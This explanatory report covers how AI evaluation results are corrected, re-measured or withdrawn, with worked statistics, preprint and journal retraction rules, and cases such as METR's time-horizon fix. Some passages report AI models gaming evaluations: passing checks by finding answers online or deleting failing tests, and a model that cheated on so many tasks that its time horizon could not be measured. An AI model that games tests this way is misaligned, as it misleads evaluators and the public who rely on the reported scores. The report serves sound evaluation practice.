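# Withdrawing and correcting AI evaluations under outside pressure

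## What is an AI evaluation report, and how can it change after publication?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves, together with the report of the result. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. Customers, journalists and regulators mostly rely on the published reports instead of running their own tests. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models' scores.

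Someone, possibly the company that built the model, may ask an evaluator to change an AI evaluation report or take it down, either because it is wrong or because it is accurate but unwelcome. Judging the request requires some knowledge of how the evaluator produced the result and what taking a report down involves in practice.

### From task set to published number

In an invented example, a small non-profit tests how well a model, Model K, repairs faulty software. It picks a benchmark of 200 repair tasks, has Model K try each one, counts 124 working repairs and publishes the claim "Model K fixes 62% of real software bugs" on its website. The non-profit is a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests a model it did not build.

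Problems with the tasks can make a report wrong. Suppose ten of the 200 tasks have checks that reject every repair, including correct ones. Without those ten, the score rises from 62% to 65% (124 out of 190). Contamination can instead make the score too high, because if the model saw the tasks and their solutions during training, the score partly measures recall. If all 200 tasks come from small hobby projects, the 62% may be correct but the word "real" is misleading. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to write down beforehand exactly which ability they mean to measure and to inspect test items by hand where they can.

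It may also be unclear which version of Model K the non-profit tested. Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send questions to a company's servers and collect the answers. The model name they enter may be an alias, which the company can point to a newer version at any time, or a snapshot, which is supposed to stay fixed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked nine developers that sell API access. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a name that pins one snapshot, and two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently leads to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on the servers is the one described in the company's safety documents. If the non-profit recorded only an alias, it may never be able to tell whether a later, different score comes from a mistake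 or a different model.

The servers that run a model can also cause errors in its evaluation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks other people's models, describes tests of this in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Researchers sent the same questions to the same openly available models through different hosting firms. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three levels of effort performed the same. Epoch AI considers bugs and instabilities at the hosts the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models, whose scores are most in demand.

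The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory, a time limit and a number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moved the score by up to 11% for one model and up to 15% for another. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held the model, harness and tasks constant and varied only the computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and most generous setups. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly stopped programs from crashing. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before. A low score on a machine with few resources may therefore reflect a fault in the setup, or it may correctly measure what the model can do with those resources, so the evaluator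 has to report which setup it used.

Evaluators also adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. They should do this on separate tasks from the ones used to calculate the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists failing to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

In the next step, scoring, a program marked 124 repairs as successful, but a model can pass such a check without doing the job, for example by finding the answer online or deleting the test that it fails. If the non-profit reads the transcripts and finds eight such successes, the score drops to 116 out of 200, or 58%. Where no program can check an answer, evaluators often use a second model to grade it, and the choice of grader can also change the score.

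The last item is the published number, with or without a margin of error. For a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, here about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 69%. Both repaired scores, 65% and 58%, fall inside it. The faults are still known errors in a known direction, but the interval matters when judging how much they undermine the original claim. The interval is also too wide for the non-profit to honestly rank Model K above a rival that scored 60%.

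Readers seldom get enough detail to retrace all this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to re-run the test. The true share may be lower, because the automated collection can miss details in a paper's appendix. They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. This matters more for corrections, because it means that most errors have no other party's result to expose them.

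### Who publishes, and who can take a report back

Developers report their own tests in a system card, usually on the day they release a model. It is often hard to tell how they arrived at the results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and no common standard governs what a system card includes. Third-party evaluators post reports on their own websites, and some keep public rankings called leaderboards. Academics release preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review, and submit to conferences and journals. Governments also have evaluation institutes. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked for comments in early 2026 on the draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces. The Center expects the users of evaluation reports to include procurement specialists and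 business managers.

Outside evaluators cannot fully replace the developer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, on social effects such as bias and privacy. The third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. But only the developer can give an authoritative account of where the training data came from or the working conditions of the people who moderate it, and no outside test would show that account to be false.

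Of these outlets, only journals have an editor who can retract a paper over its authors' objections. Machine-learning conferences, where much of the academic work appears, generally have no one with that power. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, points out that these conferences cannot force authors to withdraw even an egregiously flawed paper, and that the largest ones have no way to attach an erratum. With a company's blog, a system card or a leaderboard, whoever runs the page can change it at any time.

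Preprint servers fall in between, and their rules differ. Withdrawing a preprint from the Open Science Framework removes the paper but leaves the title, the authors' names and any reason the author gives, according to the help page *Withdrawing a Preprint*. *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), from the biology server bioRxiv, tells authors to post a revised version if they only want to correct something, and to withdraw the paper if they can no longer stand by their conclusions. The server may also act on its own if an author's institution reports fraud.

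AI researchers mostly use arXiv, where authors can delete a paper only until it is announced. After that, under the rules in *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal adds a new version, which becomes the paper's default page. This page publicly states who withdrew the paper and why, and has no download. The full text of earlier versions stays available under a banner that warns of the withdrawal. arXiv does not accept journal publication or an update to the paper as a reason for withdrawal, and it handles copyright complaints through a separate procedure.

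Small changes leave a trail too. Authors cannot alter an announced paper, or even the comment line beneath its title, without creating a new numbered version. The help page *To replace an article* gives the reason, which is that an unnumbered change would in effect carry the date of the older version. arXiv asks authors to state what they changed. (A correction can still go unnoticed, since the daily e-mails to subscribers leave out revisions after the fifth version.)

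As the host, arXiv has stronger powers than authors do. Under its *Submission agreement*, it may withdraw a paper that violates its policies, and it reserves the right to remove any submission. It has rarely used such powers. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) puts moderator-initiated retractions and corrections at under 0.1% of submissions. Withdrawal itself is not unusual. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, withdrawn for reasons ranging from critical errors to policy breaches. But an author who has posted a trade secret or a dangerous method on arXiv cannot take it down by withdrawing the paper, because only arXiv can remove it.

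### Kinds of change

Five kinds of change recur, and they form a rough scale by how much of the original claim readers have to give up.

- **Silent edit.** The publisher changes a report without telling readers. The non-profit replaces 62% with 65% overnight, and everyone who quoted the old figure now seems to have misquoted it. Journal watchers speak of a "stealth correction", a term that *Academ-AI* (2024) uses for published articles that change without a formal notice. It stands lowest on the scale because people tend to use it for small things, but nothing keeps it small.
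- **Correction.** The publisher states what changed, and the main claim survives. A dated note explains that ten tasks were faulty and that the score is 65%.
- **Re-measurement.** A changed method or task set yields a new result, which replaces the old one without calling it a mistake. Next year's edition has 300 tasks and a better harness, and Model K scores 71%.
- **Deprecation.** The maintainers, or somebody else with standing, announce that people should stop using a benchmark, though it stays available. Perhaps its answers have leaked, or every new model scores close to 100%.
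- **Withdrawal.** The publisher announces that readers should no longer rely on the report. Journals call this retraction.

Corrections are easy to confuse with re-measurements, and an evaluator who doesn't want to admit a mistake has a motive to present one as the other. Version numbers help a little. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a three-part number for evaluation software, in which the last part changes for a bug fix, the middle one for additions or adjustments, and the first for a significant redesign. If a score changes after a bug fix, the old score was probably wrong, but a change after a redesign doesn't necessarily mean that.

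Withdrawing a report also differs from deleting it. Deleting its web page without explanation is a silent edit of the whole report, because nobody tells readers to stop relying on the contents, which remain in citations and screenshots. Publishers can also redact a report openly or silently, removing particular information because it is confidential or dangerous.

A report can also go out of date without being edited, because the model it describes can change. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change to the model behind a given name. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) adds that developers rarely revise a model's documentation, even after major changes to the model.

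When a published report changes, readers may still be able to compare versions, because somebody may have kept the old one. An evaluation that is never published has no old version and no readers who relied on it, and outsiders may not know that it took place. Reuel and colleagues observe in *Evaluation Cards* that developers report an inconsistent set of tests from model to model, which makes the gaps very hard to define. Preregistration, in which the evaluator records the planned experiments before testing starts, would narrow the gaps by making a missing report visible, provided that the record is public. Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and whether it appears, and whoever holds it can use it before or after publication.

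### Who asks, and with what behind the request

In this report, external pressure means a request or demand from someone other than the authors, backed by something that person can give, withhold or threaten. Even a polite email to the non-profit about a faulty task is pressure if it comes from the firm that supplies Model K free of charge, because the firm could stop doing so. The same email from a stranger is only a request.

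| Who asks | What they can offer | What they can withhold or threaten |
|---|---|---|
| The tested company | Early access to unreleased models, free computing, technical details that only it has | Loss of access, shorter test periods, legal action under its terms of service |
| The authors' employer | Pay, promotion, permission to publish | Refusal of permission, reassignment, dismissal |
| A government | Money, legal authority, secret information | Budget cuts, secrecy rules, a narrower mandate for its institute |
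| A funder | The next grant | The end of the current one |
| Expert critics | A diagnosis of the error, sometimes with data | Damage to the authors' standing |
| The press | Attention | An embarrassing story |

One party can hold two of these positions. For example, the employer is also the tested company when staff test their own company's model, and the employer is the government when staff work for a public institute.

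The company being tested usually has the most leverage over an evaluator. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. The same article quotes METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, disclosing that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises or systems by agreement, depend on the developer even more. Terms of service can also constrain evaluators who test only publicly available products. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage it.

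None of this shows that a request is mistaken. The company knows which snapshot the alias pointed to and how its servers behaved that week, and the evaluator may not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's own scores and to investigate large discrepancies, because a gap can mean that they tested the model in a degraded state. Suppose Model K's maker threatens to cut off the non-profit's access and claims, in the same letter, that a server truncated a third of the answers. The threat is pressure, but the non-profit can still check the claim about the server in its logs.

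## When does an error call for a correction, and when for withdrawal?

Suppose the non-profit checks its logs and finds that a server did cut off a third of Model K's answers, as the company said. The published 62% is then almost certainly too low, and nobody can say by how much without running the test again. The non-profit could add a note, replace the number later, or tell readers to stop relying on the report. AI evaluators have no settled rules for this choice, but academic journals do, and those are the natural place to start.

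### The rules for journals

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, issued the third version of its *Retraction guidelines* in September 2025. It advises editors to consider retracting an article if its content or data are so seriously flawed that readers cannot rely on its findings and conclusions, whether the cause is an honest error, a naive mistake or misconduct. COPE states that retraction serves to correct the literature, not to punish authors.

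Whether an error calls for a correction or a withdrawal depends less on its size than on its effect on the main claim. In Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, the journal-ethics manager Kristin Inman presents her own workflow based on COPE's advice. In her workflow, an error qualifies for a correction if it is small, doesn't change the underlying conclusions and has no link to misconduct. This leaves out large errors that don't affect the conclusions. The previous version of COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) fills that gap by advising against retraction when the main findings are still reliable and a correction would deal with the errors.

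Several other grounds for retraction concern the authors' conduct and can apply even when an article is accurate. Inman lists plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, unethical research, compromised peer review and failure to disclose a major conflict of interest. She also lists meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, if their conclusions rely on work that has since been corrected or retracted.

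Editors who have a credible concern but too little information to decide can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers in the meantime. COPE recommends one if the inquiry will take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The inquiry can end with no change, with a correction or retraction, or with the concern unresolved, in which case the warning may remain permanently.

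COPE also advises against retracting a paper because of uncertainty alone. It says an editor who cannot get the necessary information should consider an expression of concern instead. The 2019 version of its guidelines also advises against retraction when authorship is disputed but there is no reason to doubt the findings.

An editor who is convinced that an article is unreliable should act as soon as possible, without waiting for unresponsive authors or for their university to finish an investigation. COPE sets no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose criticism has led journals to retract many papers, told Retraction Watch that this is too vague, since a notice can take many months to appear after the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit. This doesn't quite answer Grey, who was asking about the delay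 between the decision and the notice.

The editor should state in the retraction notice who is retracting the article and why, and the notice should be free to read. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also says that journals should keep retracted articles publicly available and label them clearly.

### A retracted study of ChatGPT

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. It appeared in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported a "large positive" effect on learning performance, $g = 0.867$. The statistic $g$ is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

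$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{ChatGPT}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.867 means the average ChatGPT user scored higher than about 81% of the students in the comparison group. Readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, the education researcher Ben Williamson told 404 Media (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026).

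Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, two researchers at the Arctic University of Norway, soon objected. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reported numerous errors in how the study had extracted data from its sources, inconsistent reporting, and problems in the analysis. The two researchers had corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving any of this, and they urged the editors to consider action, including retraction.

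Their most concrete charge was that the headline number was too high. The study's forest plot, a chart of the pooled studies' results, showed an effect of about 0.5, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). That would put the average ChatGPT user above about 69% of the comparison group. Wang and Fan had called effects of 0.456 and 0.457 "moderate", so they would have had to drop the word "large", but the effect would still have been positive. If this had been the only fault, a prominent correction might have been enough.

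The critics also found that Wang and Fan had included a study that was already retracted, several that they had mislabelled, and others that were too small or reported implausibly large effects. Many of the studies did not properly control for other differences between the groups. Recalculating the average from studies like these would correct the arithmetic but still give no good estimate of whether ChatGPT helps students.

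The journal retracted the paper nearly a year after publication. In the retraction notice, quoted by 404 Media, the editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, and added that the authors had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. The editor did not conclude that ChatGPT fails to help students. A retraction on these grounds removes evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

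Researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, and detailed criticism was public for most of the year before the retraction. Four months after the paper came out, COPE published advice on expressions of concern that closely fits this situation. Neither 404 Media nor Plagiarism Today mentions the journal issuing an expression of concern.

### Reports that have no journal

COPE wrote its rules for journal articles, though according to a footnote in the 2019 version, they may also apply to preprints and other published documents. COPE (2018) noted that preprint servers had no shared standard for handling seriously flawed papers. Whether a rule suits a blog post, a system card or a leaderboard has to be checked rule by rule.

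Unreliable findings justify withdrawal from a website as much as from a journal, because they mislead readers in the same way. The rule about meta-analyses also applies to leaderboards that average several benchmarks into a single index. If one of those benchmarks turns out to be broken, whoever runs the leaderboard has to recompute the index or take it down.

Copyright infringement applies less well as a reason to withdraw an evaluation. If the non-profit copied its repair tasks without permission, it may have to remove them from view, but the 62% figure would be no less accurate, so redaction fits better than withdrawal. Manipulated peer review doesn't apply to a report that was never peer reviewed. COPE also treats undisclosed use of AI as a form of deception, but evaluators routinely use a model to grade answers, and an evaluator who forgot to mention this has omitted a setting that a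 correction can add.

When an evaluator hides a conflict of interest, it is harder to decide between correction and withdrawal. Suppose the non-profit took money from Model K's maker and didn't disclose it. If the tasks and logs are public, anyone can rerun the test, and a correction that discloses the payment repairs most of the damage. If the tasks are secret, readers have to take the non-profit's word for the result, and the concealment gives them reason to doubt its word. In that case, it seems right to be as strict as a journal and withdraw the evaluation.

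The largest difficulty is finding someone independent to decide between correction and withdrawal. COPE gives the final decision to the editor, partly to limit the influence of business interests, except when the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. An evaluator that publishes on its own website is author, editor and publisher at once, and a developer deciding whether to correct its own system card is also the tested company. COPE's exception would therefore apply to nearly every such report, but there is nobody else to take over the decision.

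An expression of concern, by contrast, needs no institution. The non-profit can put a dated warning at the top of its page today that a server truncated some answers, then decide between correction and withdrawal after rerunning the test. If the concern proves unfounded, it can say so and remove the warning.

### When the benchmark is at fault

One faulty benchmark can spoil many people's reports. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) give seven criteria for when maintainers should retire a benchmark and describe how to do it. They distinguish full deprecation from partial deprecation, in which the maintainers repair or remove the bad parts and keep the rest under a new version number.

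| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models score close to the maximum, so scores hardly separate them | None specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked test data | Often partial: remove the leaked items |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers reward a shortcut, such as calling every case normal when anomalies are rare | Often partial: rebalance the items |
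| Annotation errors | The answer key contains mistakes | Partial if they are few and correctable, otherwise full for the affected subset or the whole |
| Task obsolescence | Nobody needs to measure the task any more, for instance unscrambling words | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test depends on a simplification that no longer fits real use | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning since the benchmark appeared | None specified |

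The proposed criteria include no thresholds and are meant to work like case law, with precedent filling in the details over time. One example shows why a single cut-off would be awkward. An audit of MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, found errors in 6.49% of all questions but in 57% of the virology questions it checked. The overall error rate could be acceptable for comparing models' total scores, but the virology rate is too high for using those questions to judge whether a model knows dangerous biology.

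The maintainers first assess the benchmark, and they should repeat this assessment regularly. If they find a serious problem, they publish a report with the reasons, a timetable, any replacement and advice on how to read old results. They then notify users, preferably through the channels where they first announced the benchmark, and directly contact those whose evaluations may have become invalid.

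Maintainers may lack the money or the will to deprecate a benchmark, so San Joaquin and colleagues would let a government agency, an industry body or a public-interest group do it without their agreement. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a safety institute urgently retires a university group's test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and informs the group afterwards. The group appeals and improves the test as the institute asks, and the institute then directs readers to the new version. Such appeals need a named contact and a timeline, and independent experts should sit on a review board. This process gives benchmarks an outside decision-maker, which reports published without a journal lack. The framework gives the government agency no comparable power over an individual evaluation report, although a version for the European Union would have the EU's AI Office require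 developers to update their own documents after a notice.

Two mock notices, based on real flaws in two versions of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, differ in their advice on old results. One declares all historical results invalid for comparison. The other tells users to drop the bad tasks and reassess the models on the rest. The second approach preserves more of the evidence, but it works only if evaluators have kept each model's result on each task. An evaluator that saved only the final percentage has to run the whole test again, which is possible only if the model is still available.

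### Four faults and their remedies

A wrong calculation is the easiest fault to deal with, because the tasks and the model's answers are fine and somebody has only counted or divided incorrectly. A correction with the recomputed score is enough if the report's main claim still holds. Suppose the non-profit had misread its 124 successful repairs as 134 and published a score of 67% instead of 62%. If its main claim was that Model K can repair most of these bugs, it can publish a correction. If the report was written to announce that Model K had overtaken a rival that scored 65%, it needs to be withdrawn.

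When some tasks are broken, the evaluator first has to find out which ones and how each model did on them. Then the question is again whether the main claim holds on the remaining tasks.

When a test does not measure what it is claimed to measure, recounting cannot fix the result. San Joaquin and colleagues cite the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. Developers commonly use it to check how well models retrieve information from long documents, but many practical systems have to find several facts and reason over them. A high score is still correct as a measure of finding one fact, and the evaluator can narrow the claim to that. This is a correction if the narrower claim was always the main one. If the whole point of the report was that the model can handle long documents, narrowing the claim abandons it, and the evaluator should call the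 change a withdrawal. ICMJE likewise accepts inappropriate methodology as a possible reason for retraction, even without misconduct.

This charge is also the easiest to make without evidence. No test reproduces real work in full, so the maker of any low-scoring model can object that the test is unrealistic. To make the objection useful, the maker has to say how the test differs from real work and give grounds for thinking that the difference changes the result, for instance that models which do well on the test do badly at the job. If specialists still disagree, the evaluator can describe the dispute in the report, much as a journal editor leaves an expression of concern in place.

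A sound result can become outdated when newer models do better. If Model K fixed 62% of the tasks in March and its successor fixes 90% in November, the March report contains no error. Withdrawing it would imply that it did, and would remove the baseline readers need to interpret the 90%. The evaluator should instead run the test again and publish both numbers with their dates and model versions. If every new model scores close to 100%, the maintainers can deprecate the benchmark and leave the old reports in place. But if the original headline read "AI cannot repair complex software", with no date or model, the evaluator should correct it, because that claim was already too broad when it was published.

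### Two hundred tasks, twenty of them broken

Suppose an evaluator gives 200 tasks to two models. Model A solves 120 and Model B solves 112, and the evaluator announces that A is better. An audit then finds 20 broken tasks. The effect of removing them depends on how many of the 20 each model had passed.

| Tasks counted | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 120 (60.0%) | 112 (56.0%) | A ahead by 4.0 points |
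| 180, if A had passed 4 of the broken tasks and B 2 | 116 (64.4%) | 110 (61.1%) | A ahead by 3.3 points |
| 180, if A had passed 14 of the broken tasks and B 2 | 106 (58.9%) | 110 (61.1%) | B ahead by 2.2 points |

A led by eight tasks, so the ranking can reverse only if A passed at least nine more of the broken tasks than B did. If the audit had found eight or fewer broken tasks, the evaluator could have ruled out a reversal from that count alone.

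It might seem to follow that the evaluator should correct the report if A had passed 4 of the broken tasks and withdraw it if A had passed 14. But that assumes that the original ranking had support. The 200 tasks are a sample from a much larger supply of similar work, and a different sample would have given different scores. By the formula for the standard error of a share, each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points on 200 tasks and by up to 3.7 on 180. For the gap between two independent scores, the errors combine:

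$$\sqrt{3.5^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for a gap of 4 points therefore runs from about −6 to +14. It includes zero, so the data never showed that A was better.

One could object that the two scores are not independent, since both models took the same tasks, and some tasks are hard for everybody. That is a fair point, and comparing the models task by task deals with it. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, say nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only A solved and $c$ the number that only B solved. The usual test statistic is

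$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{8}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and it has to reach about 1.96 to support a ranking at the conventional 95% level. That requires $b + c$ to be 16 or less. (An exact calculation is stricter and allows only 12.) The models would have to agree on at least 184 of the 200 tasks. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 98. Two versions of one model might agree that closely, but two companies' models probably wouldn't.

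So unless the models agreed that closely, the claim that A is better should have been withdrawn even before anyone looked for broken tasks. Announcing that B is better would repeat the original mistake, because B leads by only 2.2 points on the 180 remaining tasks, with a standard error of about 5.2 if the scores are independent. An honest notice would state that this test does not show which model is better. If the report's main claim was that both models solve around 60% of the tasks, a correction is enough, regardless of which broken tasks A had passed.

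The audit would matter far more if the evaluation had 2,000 tasks instead of 200, in the same proportions. The standard error of the original gap would fall to about 1.6 points, and a 4-point lead would be well supported. If removing 200 broken tasks then turned that lead into a 2.2-point deficit, the audit would have reversed a ranking that readers had good reason to believe, and withdrawal would be the right response to the audit alone.

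### Who asks, and why

Suppose that the list of 20 broken tasks came from Model B's maker, which wants its model ranked first and may cut off the evaluator's access if it doesn't get its way. The evaluator can check each entry by submitting a repair that it knows to be correct and seeing whether the program rejects it. The result doesn't depend on who sent the list. Similarly, both supporters and opponents of ChatGPT in schools could compare Wang and Fan's 0.867 with the paper's forest plot.

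COPE likewise advises journal editors to investigate concerns however they arrive and to reply neutrally and factually. Its flowchart *How to respond to whistle blowers when concerns are raised directly* (2015) warns that allegations may be aggressive or personal, and tells editors to stay polite and not get drawn in. Discover's *How Should Science Deal with Online Comments?* quotes COPE's test for anonymous complaints, which is whether they "contain specific and detailed evidence to support the claim".

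Motive still matters in deciding how closely to check, because it affects which errors people look for. Engineers at B's maker will have started with the tasks that B failed. All 20 of their complaints can be correct and the list can still favor B. Suppose A passed 14 of these tasks and B passed 2, and the benchmark contains another 20 broken tasks that nobody has reported, of which A passed 2 and B passed 14. Removing only the reported tasks puts B ahead, 61.1% to 58.9%. Removing all 40 puts A back ahead, 65% (104 of 160) to 60% (96 of 160). The evaluator should therefore use the list as a reason to audit all 200 tasks, with criteria set in advance and reviewers who don't know which model passed which tasks.

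Motive also affects how much weight a complaint deserves before anyone has checked it. A company that disputes every poor score would have complained whether or not this report was right, so its complaint is no evidence of an error. Evaluators under pressure may find it harder to remember that the complaint is no evidence against an error either. If A's maker reported that A's score was too high, that would deserve some belief straight away, because the company would be acting against its own interest.

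An evaluator cannot check some claims. If B's maker blames the result on a fault in its own servers but doesn't share the logs, the evaluator has to rely on the company's honesty, and the company's interest in the outcome becomes a reason for doubt. The evaluator can ask for the logs and meanwhile tell readers that the company disputes the result. Without the logs or a new test, it has no grounds for a withdrawal.

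Editors sometimes mix their judgment of a complaint with their judgment of the person making it. In an account on COPE's website, a journal describes how a critic using the pseudonym "Clare Francis" accused it of publishing the same work twice and insisted that it withdraw the paper. The editors compared the two papers in detail and found no duplication. They also argued that pursuing such matters under a pseudonym is unethical, but if their comparison was right, the complaint was unfounded whoever made it.

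## How have published AI results been corrected in practice?

The rules in the previous section work only if someone notices a fault, the publisher admits it and readers can still find the old result. Between early 2025 and September 2026, AI evaluators and developers varied widely in how carefully they handled corrections. METR disclosed the formula it had got wrong. OpenAI changed numbers in a launch announcement several times within two days, and the sequence of changes is known mainly because an internet archive had saved copies of the page.

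### A misplaced penalty in METR's time horizons

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it. It runs each model on about 230 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 3 March 2026 entry in the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements."

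METR assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. METR meant to pick the $h$ and $\beta$ that made the model's passes and failures most probable, but its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too flat. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, deliberately to stop a curve from following noise. METR (2026) concedes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that pulling the slope towards zero "was not well motivated".

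An invented example shows why a flatter curve matters. Suppose the data fix a strong model's success rate at 80% on two-hour tasks. The model's horizon, where the curve drops to 50%, is 11.3 hours with a slope of 0.8 and 14.5 hours with a slope of 0.7. For a weak model that passes only 20% of two-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers the horizon from 21 minutes to 17. So the penalty exaggerated the gap between strong and weak models.

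METR reports that the fix lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The news site Aigazine had reported an original estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model. The fix reduced that to 11 hours 59 minutes, a drop of about 17%. This change is small compared with the uncertainty METR had already disclosed, a 95% interval of six to nearly 98 hours around the original estimate.

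METR then tested other defensible choices in its method, and some changed the results more than the error had. Leaving out the public tasks, which a model could have seen in training, cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became much steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks.

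METR kept its method and published these alternatives beside it, which seems the right way to treat a debatable choice. Publishing them also means that if a company later asks METR to switch to whichever variant makes its model look best, readers can already look up how each variant affects the results.

Anyone can also undo the March correction, because the analysis code and raw data are public. The later post charts every model's horizon with and without the penalty. The first announcement was the weak point because the log entry did not give the size or direction of the change, and the full explanation came 17 days later.

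The same page still offers Time Horizon 1.0, which METR replaced in January 2026. For the new edition, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This was a re-measurement, since the old figures were fair measurements on a smaller set of tasks. The figures before 3 March came from a fault in the calculation, and METR used the word "mistake" only for those.

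### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. The model cheated on enough tasks that its time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating. METR (2026) published the time horizons from all three ways of counting it.

| How METR counts attempts that cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
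| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which left little to constrain the curve. METR warned that it considers none of the three a robust measurement.

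METR's report on Sol didn't need correcting, but it might soon have if METR had published only the standard figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure alone would have made Sol look roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI could then have argued that some of the "cheating" was legitimate problem-solving, and METR would have been defending a number it didn't trust. Because METR published three values, there is much less to dispute.

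The drawback of publishing all three estimates with a warning is that people can quote the largest and drop the warning. According to its time horizons page, METR usually publishes a horizon once it has an estimate it can stand behind. Withholding all three would have followed that policy, but the public would not have learned the most useful finding, that this method had stopped working for this model.

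### FrontierMath, with faults in 42% of its problems

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tier 4 is the hardest part. A program compares the model's answer with the official one, so if the official answer is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong.

Epoch AI knew early on that some of the benchmark's problems were faulty, but badly underestimated how many. When it analyzed how many of the problems models could solve, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of them and assumed 10% to be safe. It estimated that current models could solve about 70% of the problems, set aside the 10% for errors, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard.

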